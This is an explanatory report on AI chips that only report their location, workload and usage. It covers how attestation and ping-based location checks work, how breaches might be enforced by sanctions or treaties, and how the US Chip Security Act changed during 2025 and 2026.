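# Reporting-only AI chips with enforcement by sanctions, inspections and treaty withdrawal

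## What a reporting-only chip does and what it leaves to governments

A reporting-only chip is an AI chip that produces evidence about itself but never slows, locks or stops because of what that evidence shows. The evidence may cover where the chip is, what kind of computation it has run or how heavily its owner has used it. AI chips are the specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. Legislators and researchers have looked to these chips for evidence of whether exported chips have stayed in the countries allowed to have them, and whether a state is keeping a promise about how it develops AI.

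If the evidence points to a breach, a government has to decide whether to respond, for example by fining a smuggler, demanding an inspection, imposing sanctions or leaving a treaty. The worth of a reporting-only chip therefore depends on how much a would-be violator fears such a response, and on whether it can come in time.

*Location verification* means checking where a chip is by timing signals between it and servers at known places, auditing the site or relying on a trusted party's statement. A *workload report* is evidence of the kind or size of computation a chip has run. A *usage log* records when and how heavily a chip ran, but not what it computed. Evidence from the chip itself comes with an *attestation*, which is a signed statement about the chip's identity or state. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip so that others can check where it came from.

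### Why chips are a point of control

Training data and algorithms are easy to copy and send across borders, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to hand over. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason for attaching oversight to hardware. It adds that companies at the leading edge need a great many chips, such as more than 100,000 H100s, for a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Few firms can supply these chips. Nvidia leads in design, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists bottlenecks further up the supply chain. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.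 Using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, the paper puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

Inspectors also have few other sources of evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how far the operator has enriched the uranium, but in an AI data centre they would find no physical trace that separates permitted computation from forbidden. Evidence about the computation has to come from the machines, their records or the people who run them.

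Controlling AI development through chips is becoming less effective, though. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives two reasons: better algorithms reach a given capability with less computation, and developers have learned to spread training over distant sites. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters that way, at ordinary internet speeds. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state breaking an agreement would hide its work by spreading it across sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. A chip also sends reports only if someone has equipped it to do so and registered it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as violations require less computing power, finding hidden chips is the first part of an agreement to fail.

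### Chips that someone can stop

*Disablement* means stopping or limiting a chip by a command, an expired licence or a built-in rule. An *off switch* is the device that does this, and many hardware proposals include one.

The simplest shutdown mechanism leaves a chip running until it receives a remote command to stop. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists "remote deactivation capabilities" among its methods for checking how states use their chips. An Executive Council could use these capabilities to disable chips when it cannot verify compliance.

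A licensed chip, by contrast, needs new permission to keep working. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) gives a detailed design in which a regulator signs a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip checks the signature and the name. It also rejects any licence whose number is not higher than the last one it used, so the owner cannot reuse a file. It then adds the allowance to its meter, and when its work exceeds the allowance, it halts until it gets another licence. Ansari cites a milder scheme from the research organisation RAND, in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its performance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) moves the check into thousands of separate security blocks on the chip, each of which stops an essential operation when its authorisation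 is out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central authority that would hand out computing budgets through such licences and could refuse to renew them.

The designs differ most in what happens when nobody acts, or when the owner unplugs the network cable.

| | If the authority does nothing | If the owner cuts the connection | What the authority can do through the chip |
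|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with a remote off switch | It keeps running | It keeps running, and a stop command may never arrive | Stop it |
| Chip under a renewable licence | It stops when its allowance runs out | It stops when its stored licences run out | Renew or refuse the licence |
| Reporting-only chip | It keeps running | It keeps running, and its reports cease | Read the reports |

The hardware difference between a chip that only reports and one that enforces limits can be slight. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, and Ansari notes that some additional logic, with maximum values set by a licence, could adapt them for governance. The same counters can therefore support a usage log or a licence scheme. According to O'Gara and colleagues, location reports could likewise "simply provide visibility to regulators" or could feed a geolock, a rule that stops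 chips from working in prohibited places. A chip is reporting-only because its maker left out the mechanism that restricts the chip based on these measurements, and a foreign buyer will want some way to check that it is absent.

Anyone in the data centre can still cut the power to a reporting-only chip, and a treaty can oblige a state to do so. One draft treaty requires owners to power down hardware when no available method gives enough assurance about its use. Inspectors or other approved checks then confirm that it stays off. But this depends on the owner's compliance, and a state that is already cheating may not comply.

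### From a report to a response

With a reporting-only chip, four things have to happen before a breach costs the violator anything:

1. The chip reports, or fails to report when it should.
2. Someone judges the report.
3. Someone decides on a response.
4. The response takes effect.

An off switch leaves fewer steps for people to carry out. A geolocked chip can stop working after a failed location check without any human decision. Under a licence scheme, someone still has to judge the case and decide at each renewal, but if they refuse, the chip stops working without further action. With a reporting-only chip, people have to carry out every step after the report, and the process can stall at any of them.

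*Monitoring* is collecting evidence about what a party is doing. A *finding* is an official judgement that the evidence shows a breach. *Enforcement* is action that penalises the violator or ends the breach. In the sequence above, monitoring produces the report, officials judge it and may issue a finding, and enforcement begins only once somebody has decided to respond. Usage differs in the literature. Ansari counts off switches and expiring licences as enforcement, alongside export controls, and uses "verification" for technical ways to confirm claims about computing. Such confirmation falls short of a finding. A valid signature shows that a particular chip sent a particular report, but officials still have to decide whether the report amounts to a breach.

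*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes random return requests, run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. BIS or an auditor would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip that does not arrive may be in China, or a courier may have mislaid it. A missed deadline would therefore lead to an investigation or inspection, and only a confirmed violation would lead to enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald say that all their mechanisms, including location checks, "detect violations rather than enforce compliance".

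### Who reads the reports, and whom they can punish

Under export controls, the seller's government receives the reports. In the United States that means BIS, but BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so Avellar and Grunewald want exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the checking. No accreditation system for such auditors exists yet. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips, is an export control of this kind. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the bill does not require a kill switch.

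The suspect in an export case is usually a company or a smuggler. Erich Grunewald, co-author of the return-request proposal, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, and someone then relabels them and ships them to China. A shipment may hold a handful of chips or 10,000. US law applies to many of the people along this route. Nvidia and the firms that build servers around its chips are liable for what a reseller does later only if they had "knowledge" of the plan, but they must ask questions when they see warning signs and may not deliberately avoid the answers. Foreign resellers are also liable. BIS can impose civil penalties on them itself, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to indict and extradite them.

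In 2026 a US indictment accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for the real machines during inspections. The case shows that a determined seller can fake the evidence, but also that the government has someone to prosecute. Punishing a middleman does not retrieve the chips from the buyer, however, and a reporting-only chip keeps working for whoever has it.

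Under a treaty, states report to each other or to a common body, and the violator may be a state. Scher and Thiergart ask how the US and Chinese governments could each verify that the other is following a bilateral agreement. They assume that governments play a major part in AI development and that attempts to cheat come from well-resourced states. No court can extradite a government, but the other parties can protest, demand an inspection, impose sanctions or withdraw. Most of these responses also do some harm to the parties that use them. The technical literature tends not to examine this problem. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their scope, and Koopmanschap and Barten turn to the hardware after noting that an agreement needs an institution to resolve disputes and penalise violations.

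Most of the treaty proposals include some power over the chip itself, perhaps because penalties against states are so uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, six of which include kill switches, offline licensing or both (one of the six, Scher and Thiergart's, is more a catalogue of options than a plan). Of the two exceptions, by Wasil and colleagues (2024) and Baker and colleagues (2025), only Baker's includes on-chip verification, so it is the closest of the eight to a reporting-only treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that combines location verification with remote enforcement, through a co-processor that needs an ongoing signed certificate from a counterparty. A treaty that relied on reports alone would depend more on diplomacy than most of these proposals do.

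### A running example

In this invented example, states A and B sign a treaty that forbids large training runs without notice. The treaty counts a run as large if it takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the federal government. Each state registers 100,000 AI chips, about 0.5% of the world total given above. Each registered chip sends both governments a signed daily report of its location, hours of use and workload size. Neither government can stop a chip remotely, and unregistered chips send no reports.

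If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, all of State B's registered chips together perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> a second. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations then takes them 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same run would take about 58 days with half the chips.

State B starts such a run on a Monday without giving notice. By Tuesday evening, State A has 100,000 reports of chips under full load. Its analysts have to work out whether the chips are training a model or serving a finished one to many users, which can also keep chips busy. If they conclude that it is a training run, A's government has to decide whether to ask B about it privately, demand an inspection or threaten sanctions, and then wait for that to have an effect. B's chips keep running in the meantime. Licensed chips would have stopped when their allowance ran out, whatever A's analysts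 concluded.

*Timely detection* is detection early enough for a response to take effect before the violator gets what it wants. If State B wants a model just over the treaty's limit, State A has about four weeks from the first reports to assess them, decide on a response and put it into effect. State A has longer if State B needs more months to put the finished model to use.

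## How a chip proves its location, workload and usage

A report from a chip is useful only if the reader can tell which chip sent it and when, so location checks, workload reports and usage logs all rely on attestation.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation uses a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The private key stays in the chip and produces signatures. Anyone may hold the public key, which can check those signatures but cannot produce new ones. A full exchange has four steps:

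1. At the factory, the maker stores a private key in the chip. It enters the matching public key in a register next to the chip's serial number and, after a sale, the buyer.
2. Later, a verifier sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that the verifier has never used before.
3. The chip signs the challenge together with its report (its count of working hours, say) and sends the result back.
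4. The verifier finds the chip's public key in the register, checks the signature and confirms that the answer contains the right number.

The random number shows that the answer is new, since the chip could not have signed the number before receiving it. The register links the key to an owner and a declared place, so a verifier might learn that the answer came from a chip that a Malaysian cloud company bought in March. Without the register, the verifier would learn only that some genuine chip answered. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) recommended combining location checks with a central chip registry for this sort of use.

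Advanced AI chips already contain unique cryptographic identifiers and can authenticate themselves to a server, according to Avellar and Grunewald. But Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, runs on Hopper chips such as the H100 without offering attestation, which it provides only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains.

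These proofs all assume that nobody has copied the private key. Scher and Thiergart call protecting it the main security issue for remote location checks, because a copied key could make a chip seem to be somewhere it is not. Whoever held the key could also sign workload reports and usage logs with any figures they liked. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical attacks, potentially by states, among the open challenges.

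One remedy is a sealed enclosure. Scher and Thiergart describe a version that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. A chip in such an enclosure is not strictly reporting-only, because the enclosure can disable it. An enclosure that erased only the signing key would be closer to reporting-only, because the chip would keep computing and its failure to answer would alert the verifier.

Another remedy is to identify a chip by measurable features of its hardware instead of a stored key. In May 2026, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposed this for GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip). Their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but a real register would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips or more and recognise each one after years of wear.

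### Location from signal timing

A verifier who also times the chip's answer gets a limit on how far away the chip can be. The challenge goes out from a *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known place, and the server measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive. Engineers call such a timed exchange a ping. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

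greatest possible distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A very cautious verifier would assume the signal travels at 300,000 km a second, the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed. That increases the radius to 1,500 km.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables take detours, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the radius. The verifier can subtract that time only if it is sure the chip cannot sign faster.

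These delays, and any that the owner adds, make the chip look farther away than it is. As long as the key is safe, nothing can make the chip look nearer, because its reply cannot travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a congested line, which is one source of false alarms. Verifiers usually ping the chip many times and keep the fastest reply.

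Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 10 milliseconds. Even by the cautious limit, the chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore. That rules out the Chinese mainland and the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. The chip could still be in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or southern Thailand. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of that city, which rules out Singapore but not the Sumatran coast across the strait.

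Timing a chip's replies to a server can often show that the chip is outside a forbidden country, and sometimes which country it is in. This is harder near borders. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would have to receive the chip's reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a location in China.

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) likens locating AI chips to Apple's Find My, which locates lost phones, but the result is much less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing another outlet's account, reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. Even at that accuracy, a verifier cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres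 apart.

Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing, but Brass and Aarne prefer timing for export controls because it is harder to falsify. A GPS receiver works out its own position, so a verifier has to trust it, whereas with timing the verifier takes the measurement itself.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) is a proposed design that adds a secure processor to an AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private version of the timing check, in which the device pings the landmark server itself, potentially without giving its identity, and then signs a limited claim such as "this device is in an allowable area". A state that does not want to publish a map of its data centres might prefer this. But the device now does the timing, so the verifier has to trust its measurement as well as its key.

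### Tests of timing

Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a rented cloud machine with a GPU. The researchers timed signals between the machine and measurement points with published coordinates, then used the shortest round trip for each point to draw a circle around that point. The machine could not be at any site that fell outside even one circle. They checked the true site and 11 decoys, all data-centre locations around the world, and the circles ruled out 9 of the decoys but not the true site.

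That result supports the basic method, but the test was fairly easy because the decoys were scattered across the globe, and two still passed. Export enforcement often needs to distinguish a chip in one Asian country from a chip in a neighboring one. The study also timed the rented machine, whereas a location check for export control needs an answer that only the registered chip could have signed.

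The researchers got tighter limits by adding many more probes at known positions. Of the 169 that responded, one recorded a round trip of under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its distant registered position. Its operator had registered the wrong position. The researchers excluded this probe by calculating which location was consistent with the most probes. If they had trusted every probe equally, that one error would have ruled out the machine's true site. A verification scheme therefore needs to check its landmark servers as well as the chips.

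### What location checks cost

CSET's *export controls* page summarises a cost-benefit comparison of pings and physical inspections, the two methods its researchers judged best. They found pings more cost-effective and thought the best system would probably be a ping network with a small number of inspections added.

Brass and Aarne estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1,000,000 to set up and run for several years. That is less than $10 for each of the 100,000 chips that State B registered in the running example. The estimate assumes unchanged hardware, so it excludes the cost of better protection for the keys. Someone would also have to write the firmware update that automates the pings and set up landmark servers near the main data-centre hubs. Avellar and Grunewald still listed both as work to be done in 2026.

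The costs of the two methods scale differently, which helps explain CSET's result. One landmark server can check every chip in its region many times a day, and checking an additional chip costs almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel to each site. But inspectors can find things that can't be detected with a ping, such as chips still in their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay-based checks give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They suggest using pings first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Video inspection costs less than a visit, but owners could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI.

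*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that tracking chips at scale would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation, and would burden honest firms while smugglers carried on. The infrastructure objection is weak against pings, which need some servers and a software update. The objection about burden is stronger, because an honest firm has to install the software and explain every late response, while a smuggler's chips may stop responding, and someone then has to go and look for them.

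### Workload reports

Location is enough for many export cases, but a treaty on training needs evidence about the computation. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a workload report could cover the quantity of computation, the data, the training techniques and whether the owner has deployed a model. Hardware could also report which chips the owner has connected to each other (the *cluster configuration*), since a large training run needs fast links among many chips.

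Scher and Thiergart describe a way of using such records that they call *compute accounting*. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did. A verifier tests the registry, and the owner then tries to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. (A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.)

In the running example, State B's 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the treaty's limit, would use about 69 million of these, or 8%. State B therefore has to account for more than 92% of its chip-hours, including the idle ones, before State A can rule out a single breach.

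The registry also has to be true. Scher and Thiergart propose that a verifier re-run part of the declared work, and a typical design would go like this:

1. The owner divides each job into segments. At the end of a segment the chip saves a snapshot of its memory. In training, this contains the model's *weights*, the numbers that the model learns.
2. The chip computes a *hash* of the snapshot, a short code that changes if anyone alters the snapshot in any way. It signs the hash and sends it to the verifier. The snapshot stays with the owner.
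3. Months later, the verifier picks some segments at random.
4. The owner supplies the snapshots from before and after each segment, with the code and data. The verifier checks the snapshots against the hashes it already holds.
5. A trusted data centre repeats the segment. The result should match the second snapshot, apart from small rounding differences.

The owner has to commit to the hashes before knowing which segments the verifier will pick, so it cannot tidy up the record afterwards.

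Random sampling keeps the verifier's work manageable. Suppose State B declares all of its chip-hours but disguises a forbidden run as other work, making about 8% of its records false. If the verifier re-runs 60 random segments, and a false record always fails the test, the chance of missing them all is 0.92<sup>60</sup>, or less than 1%. If a year's work is divided into a million segments of 876 chip-hours each, a trusted data centre with 1,000 chips could re-run 60 of them in a little over two days. Smaller lies are harder to catch. If only 0.5% of the records were false, the same 60 tests would miss them all about three times in four.

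Convincing both states that the trusted data centre will not leak what it re-runs is harder than doing the sums. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". Their accounting covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, and they note that future agreements may also have to cover later training stages and the use of finished models.

A hash alone reveals almost nothing about the model, but the total computation in the record shows roughly how ambitious a project is, and a series of reports shows how fast it is moving. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a US–China agreement much like the one in the running example. It argues that each extra measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves each side less sure of what the other is doing. Better AI analysis makes this trade-off harder because software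 that finds violations in the data can also find secrets.

FlexHEG is meant to reduce this trade-off. Its secure processor could compare a chip's memory with the declared workload locally and report only whether they match. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Some versions could also control which other chips a chip may connect to, a function that a reporting-only chip would have to leave out.

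Outsiders can sometimes check a workload claim without relying on the chip's own reports. In November 2026 a research group called UnemploymentLabs examined models whose developers had published the weights, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains that before training starts, software fills the model with pseudo-random numbers, splitting the job among the chip's processing units. Hopper chips have 132 of these units, Blackwell B-series chips 148 and Blackwell GB chips 152, so each family leaves a different pattern. When the researchers repeated the process with different unit counts, the statistics of their numbers matched those of the published models only with the Blackwell counts.

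This could contradict a false statement about which hardware a developer used. It cannot show where the chips were or how the developer got access to them, as the researchers acknowledge. It also does not work on models whose weights stay private.

### Usage logs

A usage log is easier to produce than a workload report and reveals less information. Most of the data for it already exists as telemetry, the routine measurements that data centres collect to keep their machines working properly.

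The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Lava identified more than 12,000 GPUs, belonging to nearly 300 organisations, through unprotected monitoring pages. The pages gave each GPU's exact model and unique identifier. Nearly 60% of the GPUs were idle when Lava looked, but the figure might have been different 15 minutes later, so a continuous log is much better evidence of usage than a snapshot.

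A database placed the internet addresses of 4,724 of these GPUs in China. They included 32 B300s, a recent Blackwell model that needs a US export licence. Lava warned that such an address "is not definitive" and that its finding did not establish a violation. The address shows where traffic joins the public internet, which may not be where the machine is. The data was good enough to start an inquiry, but the chips had not signed it, and a treaty partner would want something harder to alter.

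O'Gara and colleagues discuss components that a sturdier log might use, including a secure meter, a clock and a *monotonic counter*, which can only count upwards. Because the count is cumulative, if a chip works offline for a week, the extra hours appear in its next report. The owner can delay that report by keeping the chip disconnected, but can hide the hours only by never reconnecting it.

**Hours** give an upper limit on computation. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training. The running example assumed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> because chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data. State A cannot tell from a log of hours how efficiently the chips worked, so it has to allow for the full rate. At that rate, State B's 100,000 chips could have passed the treaty's limit after about 12 days of constant use, though the actual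 run would take 29 days. From day 12 onwards, State A can no longer confirm from the log that State B is complying, even if the chips are only answering customers' questions.

**Power** use shows whether the logged hours are plausible. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling. If the chips' logs show an idle month but the site's electricity meter shows heavy use, the logs are probably wrong. This check is valuable because the meter does not depend on the chips' keys. Power is much less useful for working out what the chips were computing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify workloads from such outside measurements when a state is trying to mislead the verifier. It could become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the owner's code, which would provide correctly labelled examples for comparison.

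**Network traffic** is more informative. During training, chips working on the same model keep exchanging *gradients*, the corrections to its weights. Once the model is finished, a small group of chips can answer each request and send out a little text. Heavy traffic among thousands of chips therefore suggests training. Light traffic no longer reliably indicates that chips are serving a finished model, because developers have found ways to train with much less communication.

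Scher and Thiergart propose physically limiting the bandwidth between a group of chips and the outside instead of interpreting the traffic. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but an outside connection that can carry text and is too slow for gradients. The owner could not efficiently use such a group in a larger training run. This goes further than reporting, because it restricts the chips whatever they report. But it does not let any government switch the chips off, and a treaty could combine it with reporting-only chips if both sides accepted the restriction.

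### What is ready in late 2026

The simpler forms of reporting are in use, while the ones that a training treaty would need most are still on paper.

| | State in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed chip identity | In use on recent chips | Proof that the key can withstand a state's attack |
| Location by timing | Early use and small tests | Automatic pings on all exported chips and a network of trusted servers |
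| Identification by hardware fingerprint | Prototype | Tests on large numbers of chips |
| Usage telemetry | In everyday use | Signatures and protection against altered records |
| Usage log fit for a treaty | Design, using counters that chips already have | Agreed format and secure meters |
| Workload report with partial re-running | Design | A data centre that both sides trust |
| FlexHEG processor | Design | A tested device and large-scale production |

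Researchers disagree somewhat about how ready verification methods are. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research and development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others after major investment in new equipment. But Scher and Thiergart also think states could verify many agreements soon if they allowed enough access. Inspectors can already count chips and install cameras, while a state that wants to keep them out has to wait for hardware that can replace inspections.

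### Silent chips and unseen users

Better hardware will not remove every gap in reporting. A chip cannot respond to a challenge if it has no power or its owner has disconnected it. An idle chip may also fail to report if its reporting software runs only when the server does. From a distance, the verifier cannot tell whether an unresponsive chip is in storage, broken or smuggled.

Verifiers expect reports only from registered chips, so they would not notice that an unregistered chip sends none. The register covers chips that a maker recorded and sold through known channels, but not older chips that escaped the count or chips from a factory outside the scheme. State A can have perfect reports from State B's 100,000 registered chips and still know nothing about another 20,000. Scher and Thiergart therefore want monitoring to begin at the factory, so that each chip enters the register before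 it can disappear.

Remote use is a different problem because every report can be accurate without identifying the user. Cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet, so the user may be in a different country from the chip. Hoefer gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running regional services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The ping would be the same in both cases. A usage log would show only that the chip was busy, and a workload report might show a large training run but not who ordered it. To find that out, a government needs the cloud company's customer records.

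## Why US legislators and Nvidia left out an off switch

In early May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, had two ideas for keeping AI chips out of China. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) describes the first, a bill to verify where chips are after they are sold. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* mentions the second, "boot restrictions", which would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Later that month eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which required chipmakers to include location-verification technology, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill did not require an off switch, although it left room for one, according to a press report in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

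A year later the drafters narrowed that opening. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, would add the Act to the House's annual defence bill. Under one of its clauses, nobody may read the Act as directing the Commerce Department to require anything that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing is another name for the geolock.)

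The clause does not forbid Commerce to require an off switch, and another clause leaves the department's other export-control powers unchanged. Commerce must also study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of exported chips, and may then require stronger mechanisms, such as an off switch. The Act therefore does not promise foreign buyers that no US rule will ever stop their chips.

### What the Act would require

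Within a year of the Act becoming law, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to show reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that Commerce names. Despite its name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

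- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for
- pings from a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce thinks can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted

A US-headquartered company that wants to use this option must certify that it keeps continuous, secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. The bill calls this statement an "attestation", a word that elsewhere means a statement that the chip signs, but here a person vouches for the chips.

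Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could let a large American cloud company file statements about its data centres in Japan while requiring a Malaysian start-up's chips to respond to pings. The chips in Japan would then produce no evidence themselves. The Act is a reporting-only law because it requires only evidence, but buyers could often comply without reporting-only chips.

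Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the audit option because "periodic" visits need not be random. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment before they arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is sound. The alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case suggests that some sellers may go to great lengths to pass an inspection.

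The Act covers only chips for data centres, and only outside the United States. Its main duty applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so chips already overseas seem to fall under it only if someone moves or resells them. Commerce could still check the location and ownership of any covered chip that has left the country, and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, partly because states could use it later to verify a treaty.

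The Act does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, according to the same clause that deals with kill switches. The checks can therefore start with software and existing chips, but those chips' secret keys will at first have only the protection they already have. Commerce must later study tampering and estimate what it would cost a smuggler to defeat the mechanisms at scale.

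### From "includes" to "may include"

The June text treats any breach of the Act, or of regulations under it, as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so Commerce can use its existing penalties. A failed location check would not be an offence in itself. Someone would have to breach a duty, for instance by exporting a chip without the required mechanism or refusing to give Commerce information it has demanded. Whether failing to report missing chips is a breach depends on how Commerce writes the regulations.

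In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, Commerce's final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is free of diversion. The duty also covers signs of tampering and allows a reasonable time for checks and repairs. In the amendment of 28 June, the final rule "may include" this duty. If Commerce left it out, and 40 of a Malaysian cloud company's 2,000 chips stopped responding to pings, whoever ran the pings would not have to tell BIS under the Act. Existing law would still require a seller to ask questions before sending that company more chips, but BIS might not learn about the 40 chips until it asked.

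This small change of wording matters more for a reporting-only scheme, where officials cannot assess a report they never receive, than for one with a geolock, where the 40 chips might stop working even if nobody told BIS. Even if Commerce keeps the duty, it still has to decide whether it falls on the maker, the exporter or the cloud company, and the June text leaves that question to public consultation.

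Other changes have also given Commerce more time and discretion. The details for May 2025 in this table come from Rehman's comparison.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | 28 June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Telling BIS about unconfirmed chips | Required within 180 days | Final rule "includes" it, within one year | Final rule "may include" it, within one year |
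| First study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| Making stronger mechanisms compulsory | Commerce "shall" | Commerce "may" | Commerce "may" |

The March version also required the first mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires them only as far as Commerce itself recommends to Congress, so a cautious department could limit what it has to require by recommending little.

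If the Act became law at the end of 2026 on the June terms, those recommendations would be due in late July 2027, draft regulations in late September and the final rule by the end of the year. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. These are the latest dates allowed, and Rehman urges Americans to press Commerce to move faster. Commerce could also waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice. To do so, it would have to find that they unduly burdened US competitiveness, conflicted with national security and left a problem with rival foreign chips that existing powers had failed to solve.

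### Where the bill stands

By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then had to merge the two bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that legislators circulated revised wording for several chip bills in November, including the Chip Security Act. The Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader of the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the final package.

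On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the Act needed to go into the package. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported this, citing people familiar with the talks, who described the changes to the chip bills as minimal. Congress had still not passed the package, and the negotiators had not published its text, so it was unclear whether the final version used "includes" or "may include", or whether it kept the clause on kill switches. Eastland's summary suggests that it kept the core duty, which would make Commerce require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The mention of inventories suggests that pings are still only one option.

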